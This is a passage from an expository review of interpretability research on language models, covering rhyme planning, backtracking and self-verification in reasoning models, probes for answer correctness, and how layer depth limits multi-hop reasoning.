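*What's the plan?* reports planning in models from 1 billion parameters, while Ma and Rui report it only at 27 billion. This is the largest apparent conflict, and it comes mostly from different definitions of planning. *What's the plan?* counts a model as planning if it reads the rhyme directly from the last word, whereas Ma and Rui require the rhyme information to move to a new position. Their measurements agree. Ma and Rui could also change the rhyme by intervening at the last word in 1-billion-parameter models, and *What's the plan?* also found that intervening at the line break had little effect in Qwen3 and Llama.

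Studies disagree on whether the words before a rhyme prepare for it. *What's the plan?* found such preparation in every model. Hanna and Ameisen found that a line written under steering was no easier to finish with the new rhyme than the original line. Their test kept the first line in the prompt and the steering on, so the model could find the rhyme without help from the second line. Removing the first line makes small effects easier to detect. Both results could be correct if Qwen models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words. Repeating the regeneration test with the last three or four words removed would show how far back the preparation goes.

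The size at which a model starts to use the line break differs between families. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B does so among the models they tested, which did not include Gemma 2 9B. Gemma-3-12B is larger than Gemma 2 9B but showed no effect. Within Gemma 2, the change seems to come between 2.6 and 9 billion parameters, if Jacopin's patching and the steering in *What's the plan?* are comparable. Within Gemma-3, it comes between 12 and 27 billion. It has not appeared in Qwen3 at 32 billion or in Llama-3 at 70 billion.

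Tokenization does not explain the difference. Gemma models split the comma and the line break into separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also split them and do not use the line break to hold the rhyme. Nobody has yet identified what in the architecture or training of the two Gemma models makes them move the rhyme there.

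## How reasoning models abandon a line of reasoning

A model can combine two facts or prepare a rhyme entirely within its activations. Reasoning models, which developers train further to write a long chain of thought before answering, also do much of their work in writing. Sometimes they drop one approach and try another, which researchers call backtracking.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model abandoning a line of reasoning while working on a riddle. The riddle is "What has cities without houses, forests without trees and rivers without water?", and the answer is a map. The table condenses the model's chain of thought and gives the researchers' label for each step.

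| What the model writes | Label |
|---|---|
| The riddle seems tricky, but it can be broken down | Initialising |
| The answer must contain cities but lack houses | Deduction |
| Cities have buildings and roads | Adding knowledge |
| It could be a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit well | Example testing |
| "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that displays cities" | Backtracking |
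| A deforested area might count as a forest without trees, but "that might be a stretch" | Uncertainty estimation |
| A map fits all three parts | Deduction |

After "Wait", the model switches from searching for a real place to searching for something that represents places. A model that only checks its work, for example by redoing a sum and getting the same result, has not changed its approach.

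### How training on checkable answers produces backtracking

The Chinese company DeepSeek described how this behaviour can arise in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and used reinforcement learning alone to turn it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 responses to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, but did not score the reasoning. Each response i, with reward r_i, then received an advantage:

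A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 responses are right and all have the correct format, each right response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely. If the model reaches the right answer more often when it abandons a failing approach, training reinforces the words that begin the change, even without a direct reward for backtracking. But every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a pointless "Wait" in a successful response also becomes more likely.

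Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and responses became much longer, which may explain part of the spike.

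The best-known example is what DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". While solving an equation with nested square roots, R1-Zero squared both sides twice, then wrote that it had reached an aha moment and should re-evaluate. In the published excerpt, it started again by squaring both sides and then considered squaring them a second time, so the restart alone is not evidence that the model found a better method.

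DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, combining reinforcement learning with example responses. It then fine-tuned six existing models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples, many of which contained written reasoning. In this process, called distillation, the smaller model learns to predict the next token of the larger model's text, including "Wait" and whatever follows it. A small model can therefore learn to backtrack by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

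### Steering vectors for backtracking

Venhoff and colleagues tested whether a direction in activation space controls backtracking in three distilled models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models wrote chains of thought for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the passages using the categories in the riddle example. For each layer, the researchers then calculated:

u = average activation in backtracking passages − average activation over the full dataset

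The average for each passage included the token just before it, to cover the point where the model turned to a new approach. The researchers rescaled u to the typical length of an activation. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding u just before a labelled passage would change the next-token probabilities, and ignored early layers where u mostly resembled particular tokens. They chose layer 17 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, layer 12 in the 8-billion model and layer 29 in the 14-billion model.

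On 50 new tasks, adding the vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The paper gives the size of the effect only in a chart. Other vectors controlled example testing and expressions of uncertainty. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking pointed in moderately similar directions, which would make sense if models often express doubt before changing course.

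The experiment shows that even a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model has a direction that influences backtracking. But the averages include the backtracking passages themselves, so the direction may partly represent words such as "Wait" instead of whatever led the model to write them.

### A direction that the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for the earlier signal. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They collected 300 chains of thought and had GPT-4o mark where backtracking began. They then ran both models on this text and recorded activations in a five-token window starting about 12 tokens before each backtracking sentence. This window usually falls at the beginning of the previous sentence, before "Wait" appears. For each model, they subtracted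 the average activation over a wider set of positions from the average over these windows to get a single vector.

Researchers added each vector to the layer-10 activations of each model as it generated text, and measured the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm".

| Model that supplied the vector | Effect on the base model | Effect on the distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |
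| Distilled model | No backtracking | Much more backtracking |

The two vectors worked about equally well and had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. A value of 1 would mean the same direction, and unrelated directions in a space this large would have a value close to 0. Both kinds of vector worked best around layer 10 of the models' 32, and vectors from the earlier window worked better than those from the start of backtracking.

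The researchers concluded that the vector does not work by directly raising the score of "Wait". Under the logit lens, the base model's layer-10 vector did not favour "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did, but they were less effective for steering. The layer-10 vector also had a much larger effect than several controls, including random noise, the average activation, and vectors for deduction or restating the problem. However, random noise did make the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often while its text stayed coherent, so part of the behaviour may be a general response to disturbance.

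These results suggest that fine-tuning reused a representation the base model already had. When the base model reads text that is about to change course, its activations shift from their usual values in a consistent direction. The distilled model has nearly the same direction but, unlike the base model, responds to it by backtracking, so the base model apparently has an input to the mechanism but lacks the rest.

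Nobody knows what the direction represents. In their summary of the work, Ward and colleagues report testing whether it represents something like uncertainty, without a clear result. The direction is active across much of the text and predicts backtracking poorly. The distilled model sometimes backtracks when it is absent or continues when it is present. Steering works at moderate strengths but not at low ones, and the researchers suspect that the model combines several signals of this kind.

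They also did not identify which components use the direction. Some attention heads or feed-forward layers after layer 10 must use it to make the model abandon a line of reasoning, and fine-tuning must have altered them or something they depend on. Because the two models have the same architecture, researchers could replace the base model's later layers with the distilled model's, a few at a time, and see when steering begins to work.

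Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined part of what happens later, at layer 15 of the same two models. They trained a crosscoder, a network that finds features shared by two models as well as features specific to one. Among its 32,768 features, they looked for the 50 that most increased the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared, and the 50 that most decreased it. Many in both groups were shared with the base model. Some existed only in the distilled model, and more of these lowered the probability of "wait" than raised it. Fine-tuning may therefore have added features that control when to continue a line of reasoning as well as when to stop, although crosscoders do not perfectly separate shared features from model-specific ones.

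Strengthening the features that promoted "wait" often just made the model repeat the word. Strengthening several of the features that suppressed it had other effects, such as making the model return to its initial approach or finish its reasoning. These examples come from a single prompt about prime numbers, but they suggest that writing "Wait" and changing approach depend on partly different features.

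### Whether training teaches the steps or their timing

Reinforcement learning might mostly teach a model when to use reasoning steps it could already perform. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff et al., 2025) tested this idea with nine pairs of base and reasoning models. For each pair, the study sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as different kinds of calculation or checking, and then trained a vector for each category that pushed the base model towards what the reasoning model would write next.

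In the combined system, the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. As long as both favour the same next token, the base model continues unaided. When they disagree, the system identifies the active category in the reasoning model and adds the matching vector to the base model. The share of the improvement that this recovers is:

(combined accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

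Four of the reasoning models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, whose developers trained them using only reinforcement learning. Four others are distilled from R1, and QwQ-32B learned from examples before reinforcement learning. The first three number columns give accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The last number column gives the recovered share, averaged over three mathematics tests.

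| Reasoning model | Base | Combined | Reasoning model alone | Average share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27% | 36% | 37% | 95% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39% | 55% | 59% | 81% |
| ORZ-7B | 64% | 76% | 88% | 62% |
| ORZ-32B | 61% | 82% | 96% | 68% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67% | 68% | 93% | −2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32% | 33% | 94% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 63% | 70% | 97% | 19% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61% | 66% | 98% | 20% |
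| QwQ-32B | 61% | 66% | 98% | 20% |

The average was 76% for the ORZ models and about 8% for the four distilled ones. The paper's summary gives 11% for distilled models, which matches its detailed results only if QwQ-32B counts as distilled. The three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models share a base model, so the base model cannot explain why ORZ-32B recovered so much more than the other two.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches timing, while distillation changes the reasoning steps themselves. In controls on the two ORZ models they tested, replacing the vectors with random directions made the combined system worse than the base model, and choosing categories at random cut the recovered share to 20–28%. The system steered only about 5–12% of tokens in the ORZ pairs.

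However, the base model receives more help than "timing" suggests. The reasoning model determines where to intervene and which category to use, and it supplied the text used to train the vectors. The accuracy scores cover all the categories together, so they do not show that the base model can backtrack when steered.

For the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied, the combined system recovered nothing. This agrees with their finding that no vector they tried could make the base model backtrack. Distillation may have built the part of the mechanism that responds to the existing direction, or training the category vectors may have failed to find directions that work.

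These results also do not show a size at which backtracking becomes possible. Among the distilled models, the recovered share rises with size, perhaps because larger base models can already carry out more of the steps in R1's reasoning. Among the ORZ models, the share is highest at 0.5 billion parameters, but training had raised that model's MATH500 score by only nine percentage points, so there was little to recover.

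### Signals of trouble and confidence in larger models

*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports features associated with backtracking in the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Goodfire studied the model with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct a layer's activations instead of imitating the layer. Nobody has shown that these features do the same job in the same way as the direction in the distilled 8-billion-parameter model.

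When researchers steered R1 by strengthening some features too far, it returned to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent, which is unusual. For instance, strengthening a feature for answering quickly shortened R1's reasoning only within a certain range of strengths. Goodfire suggested that reasoning models may detect abnormal activations and compensate for them, but had not tested this systematically.

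Similar recoveries occur in Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analysed 146 cases in which the model drifted off topic, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject. Features associated with backtracking were weakly active during most of the off-topic text, became more active as the correction approached and peaked shortly after it began. This timing fits an internal signal that comes before the written correction, but it does not show that these features caused the correction.

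*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, November 2026) gives stronger evidence about one possible signal, confidence. The study examined three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at points where they had proposed an answer and could have stopped. At each point, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low-confidence answers from the average for high-confidence ones.

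Subtracting this vector after a proposed answer raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or a similar word by 36 to 42 percentage points. Adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. A vector computed directly from cases where the models stopped or went on was about as effective, but it hardly changed the confidence the models reported. Confidence therefore seems to influence whether a model stops, but the signal for stopping is not identical to confidence.

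In ordinary chains of thought, reported confidence correlated only weakly with whether the model stopped (0.22 within a chain). The experiment also covers only what happens after the model proposes an answer, whereas in the riddle example the model changed course before it had one.

*The Value Axis* (2026) proposes a broader signal, a direction that represents whether the model is on the right track, which could apply before any answer exists. None of these studies traces how specific attention heads and feed-forward layers turn such a signal into a new approach.

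### Whether "Wait" marks a real change of course

Once a model has reached an answer, further reflection rarely changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters on five mathematics tests. They defined a reflection as the text between one proposed answer and the next. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first proposed answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

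Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in their 32-billion-parameter models, which proposed an answer about eight times per response even though about 87% of responses contained only one distinct answer. Adding the confidence vector partway through a response led the models to propose about four fewer answers and write about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Much of the hesitation after a first answer is therefore unnecessary, as one would expect if reinforcement learning rewards every "Wait" in a successful response and distillation then copies it.

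Looking for actual changes of strategy is a stricter test than looking for a word that signals one. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning and used GPT-4o to look for such changes in more than a million responses. GPT-4o found them in about 6% of responses, and they did not become reliably more helpful as training went on. On mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 14% of the time when it changed strategy and 33% when it did not.

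Hard problems may cause both errors and changes of strategy. Comparing responses to the same problem reduced the accuracy gap between those that changed strategy and those that didn't to about eight percentage points. This comparison still doesn't show that changing strategy did harm, because the model may have changed when an attempt was already going wrong. Prompting the model to reconsider raised its accuracy on mathematics from 32% to 41%, so reconsidering can evidently help a model that gains little from its own changes of strategy.

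There is also evidence that the use of "Wait" depends on how the reasoning is going. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability of the word at the start of each new paragraph in the distilled 32-billion-parameter R1 model. It averaged 26% in responses that ended in a wrong answer and 15% in those that ended in a right one. "Wait" was also linked to wrong answers in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions. A habit of style would produce this difference only if it were more common on hard problems.

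Hwang and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at successive points to track the probability of the correct answer. In responses that reached the right answer, this probability often jumped. Before the jump, "Wait" tended to introduce a reconsideration or another approach, while after it the model usually returned to a result it had already reached. This helps reconcile the evidence, since Kang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues studied what happens after a proposed answer, when there is often nothing left to change.

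*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) distinguishes isolated repairs from bursts of repeated backtracking late in a response. In 6,000 responses by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 60 competition problems, the bursts were more common in wrong responses. The same tendency appeared in 11 other combinations of model and dataset.

A model can also reverse its answer without writing anything, so counting uses of "Wait" would miss these reversals. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through internal steps instead of a written chain of thought. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another for at least three. In 72% of these reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The model ended at the correct answer in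 52% of reversals.

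## How reasoning models check their own answers

After reaching an answer, a model can write out a check, for instance by substituting the answer back into an equation. Its activations can also encode an estimate of whether the answer is right, even when the text shows no sign of it. The model may or may not act on this estimate by stopping or trying again. Writing a check, holding an estimate and acting on it each need separate evidence.

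### A check on a number puzzle

*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, by Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), gives the most detailed account of how a reasoning model checks its answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters, on a single task, the number game Countdown, using the reinforcement learning recipe behind R1-Zero. In Countdown, the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target.

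Training on one task made the model's responses almost uniform. The model tries one combination of numbers after another and writes after each whether it reaches the target. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it wrote the following.

| Combination | Result the model wrote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
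| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

The first result is wrong, since 40 − 14 − 20 is 6. The verdict is still right, because neither 6 nor the written result is 28. The check seems to compare the written result with the target without testing the arithmetic that produced it.

Because the format never varies, Lee and colleagues could examine the activations just before the model writes "this" or "not". In the last line of the puzzle, the result 28 matches the 28 in the prompt. They expected attention heads to detect the match, and looked for heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target number when the model had reached that number. They found 33 such heads among the model's 576, all but one in the first 22 of 36 layers.

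Feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then push towards a verdict. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum:

output = Σ m_j v_j

Each v_j is a fixed vector from the layer's weights, and m_j measures how strongly the current input activates it. To find the relevant vectors, Lee and colleagues trained a probe in each layer to distinguish right from wrong attempts. The probes' accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. In each layer, they then picked the 50 vectors closest to the probe's direction for a right attempt and the 50 closest to its direction for a wrong one. Under the logit lens, several vectors in the first group promoted words like "yes", "exactly" and "correctly". Several in the second promoted words for "failed" or "not enough", often in Chinese.

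### Disabling the check

The researchers tested these components on 300 puzzles that the model normally solved. When they switched off all 33 heads at each verdict, the model almost always rejected its own correct solutions and kept trying combinations.

To find a smaller set, they calculated from the weights how strongly each head's output would activate the success vectors, then disabled the highest-scoring heads one by one. Disabling three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to reduce most of the success vectors' activations to around zero or below. The model therefore appears to default to "not" and to change this only when these heads detect a match.

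Disabling the success vectors alone had a weaker effect. The probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.5 and 0.7 (the paper gives several figures), but on average it was still the most likely word. Disabling the failure vectors as well made the model miss more of its correct solutions, because the activation function in Qwen2.5-3B gives inactive units a small negative value instead of zero. A failure vector multiplied by a negative number points towards success, so even the inactive failure vectors were helping the model accept a right answer.

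Adding the probe's direction for a correct attempt can also make the model accept a wrong answer. In one example, the target was 46, but the steered model reached 52 and wrote that it had found the solution. Lee and colleagues give only a few such examples and no success rate.

The three heads are only part of the circuit. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets, some with as many as 17 heads, that also stopped the check when disabled. Countdown is an unusually easy case because the prompt contains the number that a right answer must match. A model checking a historical date or a step in a proof has to rely on what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues suspect that similar directions in the activations serve such checks, but they did not look for the components that would feed those directions.

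A check that only compares two numbers can easily miss an error that appears in both. *The Validation Gap* (2025) examined how small models detect arithmetic errors and identified "consistency heads", which respond to whether the digits of a calculated result match those of the final answer. Patching a few of these heads made four models, including the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, much better at detecting errors repeated in both places. None of the four is a reasoning model, so heads that compare numbers evidently don't require training on long chains of thought.

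### Internal estimates of correctness

In most problems the model has no target to compare its answer with, but its activations may still indicate whether the answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested this on six reasoning models. They split each chain of thought at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract the intermediate answer from each piece and mark it right or wrong. They trained a small classifier to predict that mark from the last layer's activation at the end of the piece. For 15 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, they settled on a linear probe.

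The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new problems. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the last column averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, so a classifier can't do well by always guessing whichever is more common.

| Reasoning model | School word problems | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles | MATH, balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 84% | 83% | 72% | 0.83 |
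| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84% | 87% | 78% | 69% | 0.82 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77% | 80% | 85% | 62% | 0.75 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89% | 89% | 91% | 70% | 0.85 |
| QwQ-32B | 83% | 87% | 82% | 78% | 0.79 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 91% | 89% | 75% | 67% | 0.83 |

Some of these accuracies overstate how well the probes work. The 83% for QwQ-32B on word problems comes from a probe that labeled nearly every answer correct, and its balanced score was only 0.49. On MATH, where the balanced scores are respectable, the probe does as well on the smallest model as on the largest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that probes work better on larger models, and within the distilled Qwen models accuracy rises with size on word problems and MATH. But on MATH the probe does better on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen than on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so model family matters at least as much as size over this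 range.

The probes do not seem to detect a single general signal of correctness. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on word problems transferred well to MATH but scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Transfer from logic puzzles to word problems was much better.

Training on long chains of thought appears to strengthen the signal. Probes did much worse on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same size and architecture as R1-Distill-Llama-8B but lacks this training. The comparison is imperfect because the instruction-trained model writes short solutions with one answer each, so the two models' probes were applied to different kinds of text.

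### Knowing and stopping

A model that made full use of such an estimate would stop reasoning once the estimate was high. Zhang and colleagues imposed this rule on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ending its reasoning on MATH at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. With a threshold of 90%, token use fell by 19% and accuracy did not change. The model had therefore been reasoning past answers that its activations showed were probably right.

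*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) raises several objections to Zhang and colleagues' work. The MATH problems were public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers. The early-stopping test allowed at most 10,000 tokens per problem, but when Nwadike and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 57% of its chains of thought exceeded that limit. Zhang and colleagues also probed only the last layer, where the computation for the next token is already complete, and did not test the effect of changing the signal.

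To rule out memorisation, Nwadike and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on a version of Countdown with an explicit marker for going back. They labelled each step by whether the target was still within reach. The puzzles have six numbers, but a simpler example has three, 10, 50 and 75, and a target of 425. After 10 + 50 = 60, the model has to go back, because 60 and 75 cannot produce 425. After 10 × 50 = 500, the target is within reach, because 500 − 75 = 425.

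Probes could predict from early in the search whether the final answer would be right, and by the end they scored about 0.94 on the same scale of 0.5 to 1. The late score is unsurprising, since by then the text largely shows whether the search has succeeded. Steering with these directions did not make the model reason better, and neither did steering with a vector that the researchers optimised specifically to make right answers more likely. In one of the better results, on 256 problems, steering corrected five wrong answers and made three right ones wrong.

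Nwadike and colleagues take this as evidence that a direction can be readable without being useful. But it doesn't show that the model ignores its estimate, because making a model more confident in a wrong sum would not correct the sum but might make the model stop looking for the mistake. The steering did change how long the model searched and how often it went back, though in no consistent pattern.

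*The Value Axis* reports effects that would be expected if a model used an internal estimate of how well it was doing. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey studied conversations in which a player guesses a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. They derived a direction in the model's activations by comparing activations just before and just after the text satisfied the rule. Pushing Qwen3-8B towards the high end of this direction made it backtrack less on competition problems and predict more often that its solution would be right. Pushing it towards the low end had the opposite effect.

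That direction tracks something broader than correctness. The researchers trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", and the value signal at that word rose. Using the word in variable names has no bearing on whether code is correct, but when they told a copy to do so, it wrote code with fewer comments, much as it did when they steered it towards high value.

The effect may not hold across models. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, rebuilt the value direction in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and found that it hardly affected how long the model reasoned. Reasoning length was affected by a different direction, which they obtained by comparing activations before and after the point in a successful chain of thought where the model became confident of the right answer and stayed confident.

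At layer 6, the correlation between steering strength and reasoning length was −0.60 for this halt vector and +0.09 for the value direction. The halt vector worked best at layer 18, with a correlation of −0.82. Moderate steering there shortened the reasoning by 31% but also cut accuracy from 72% to about 56%. The vector makes the model stop whether or not it has the right answer.

In this model, a measure of confidence typically levelled off after about 1,650 tokens, while the reasoning ran to about 3,700. Compared with stopping at the best possible moment, the extra reasoning lost a right answer on 21% of problems and gained one on 5%. Nobody can pick the best moment without knowing the answer, so these figures overstate how much a practical stopping rule could help. Jayabahu and Adeleke then trained the model to reproduce the effect of the halt vector from the point where it could first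 answer correctly. Training on only 24 problems shortened its reasoning by about 24% on five other tests, with little change in accuracy. The same training with the value direction or a random direction had almost no such effect.

A model's readiness to stop reasoning can also be unrelated to whether its answer is right. Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, briefly disabled feed-forward units that keep a model reasoning after it has answered, and used the model's reaction to decide whether to let it continue. The reaction indicated how settled the model was on its answer, but distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (0.502).

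### Two 3-billion-parameter models

Size doesn't seem to be the main reason some models check their answers and others don't, because two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores. After about 30 of the 250 training steps, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama reached only 30%.

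Before the training began, Qwen already checked results and abandoned failing attempts fairly often, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally, so the training had little to build on in Llama. Gandhi and colleagues tested this explanation by first fine-tuning Llama on worked examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included backtracking and sometimes checking. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen.

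The controls support this result. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or with one full of placeholder tokens, left Llama at 30 to 35%, so longer responses alone did not help. Examples that showed checking and backtracking but ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama had therefore learned a way of working from the examples rather than the solutions. Further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these behaviours also brought Llama up to Qwen's level, while similar text with few of them did not.

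Size made some difference. Llama 3.1 70B showed more of these behaviours than the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but it still rarely backtracked. Qwen2.5-3B showed each behaviour more often than either Llama model.

Qwen's later training also shows why counting written checks can mislead. At first the model wrote that a result was too high, but later it just tried combinations until it found the answer. Lee and colleagues' model, trained from the same Qwen model on the same game, still wrote a verdict each time, but in two or three words.

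### What was there before reinforcement learning

Written self-reflection is common in base models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families on 500 MATH questions and found self-reflection in nearly all of them. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, already wrote "Aha", "wait" and suggestions to verify the problem. R1-Zero reflected more often, but more reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

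Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the training method that can lengthen responses without improving them. The method divides each response's total reward or penalty by the number of tokens. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.6, each token in a 1,000-token response receives −0.0006, but each token in a 4,000-token response receives only −0.00015. Because longer wrong answers are penalised less per token, a model can learn to produce more of them. A rise in response length during training is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to check its work.

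The ability to notice errors seems to develop during pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested partly trained OLMo-2 models on reasoning that contained deliberate mistakes. With more pretraining compute, the models pointed out errors more often, and on a coding task they also became somewhat better at correcting them. Compute grows with both model size and the amount of training text, so this trend does not show how much each contributes.

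Lee and colleagues' interventions suggest that the components of the check also come from pretraining. They got the original Qwen2.5-3B to follow the same format by showing it five worked puzzles. Disabling the 33 heads then disrupted its verdicts almost every time, although the model sometimes recovered and accepted the solution later. Disabling only the three heads in layer 17 disrupted them less often. Reinforcement learning seems to have concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer heads.

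This may not be true of every task. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports attention heads that hardly matter in a base model but become critical after training on mathematics. These heads serve reasoning in general rather than just checking, so the two results are compatible.

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model, was harder to disrupt. Lee and colleagues had to disable 351 of its 1,920 attention heads for a nearly complete effect, and even then the model usually rejected a correct solution at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. It may have several ways of checking the same result. Disabling nearly a fifth of a model's heads could also disrupt other abilities, so this is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the result in the 3-billion-parameter model.

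Checking an answer against a target in the prompt is not unique to large models. A 3-billion-parameter base model has the necessary components, and models of that size can learn to use them well if their earlier training included enough examples of checking. Internal estimates of correctness also appear in even smaller models. There is a stronger case that size matters when the prompt contains nothing to compare the answer with, because the model must then judge the answer using its own knowledge, and larger models generally know more. None of these studies traced that kind of check in a model of any size.

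## Why a mechanism may appear only above a certain size

Within a model family, a larger model usually has more and wider layers, and its developers may train it on more text. Any of these differences could explain why a mechanism appears only in the larger model. When the models come from different families, differences in the training objective or the design of the attention heads could also explain it.

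### Depth and the number of hops

Small models may lack latent multi-hop reasoning because they have too few layers. A model that works step by step has to work out the state before it can look up the state's capital. To test how many layers this takes, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on invented facts, such as who is whose instructor, and on questions that chain two, three or four of these facts. The table shows the models' accuracy on new questions by number of layers.

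| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

To get above 90%, the models needed about one more layer for each extra hop. Activation patching in a 12-layer model showed why. Changing the first person in a four-hop chain affected the answer mainly in layer 1, changing the second affected it mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing people further along the chain affected it in later layers. This sequence is much stricter than any that researchers have found in pretrained models, perhaps because the network learned only these facts and questions.

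Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for a chain of k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per activation value, d is the width of the model and H is the number of heads per layer. In "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", the relations come before the name, so the activations at those words cannot depend on Jennifer. Information about the relations can reach the last four tokens only through attention. Each head delivers at most one vector, or pd bits, to each of these tokens, so they receive at most 4LHpd bits across L layers. The proof constructs two relations that can be chained into at least 1.5^k different mappings from people to people. Distinguishing these mappings takes more than k/2 bits, so 4LHpd must be at least k/2.

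This bound is far too weak to explain the table. For GPT-2 small with 16-bit values, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops. The proof also assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person named. A separate argument shows that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for chains of every length, but it does not show how fast the number of layers must grow. The evidence for one layer per hop therefore comes from the experiment.

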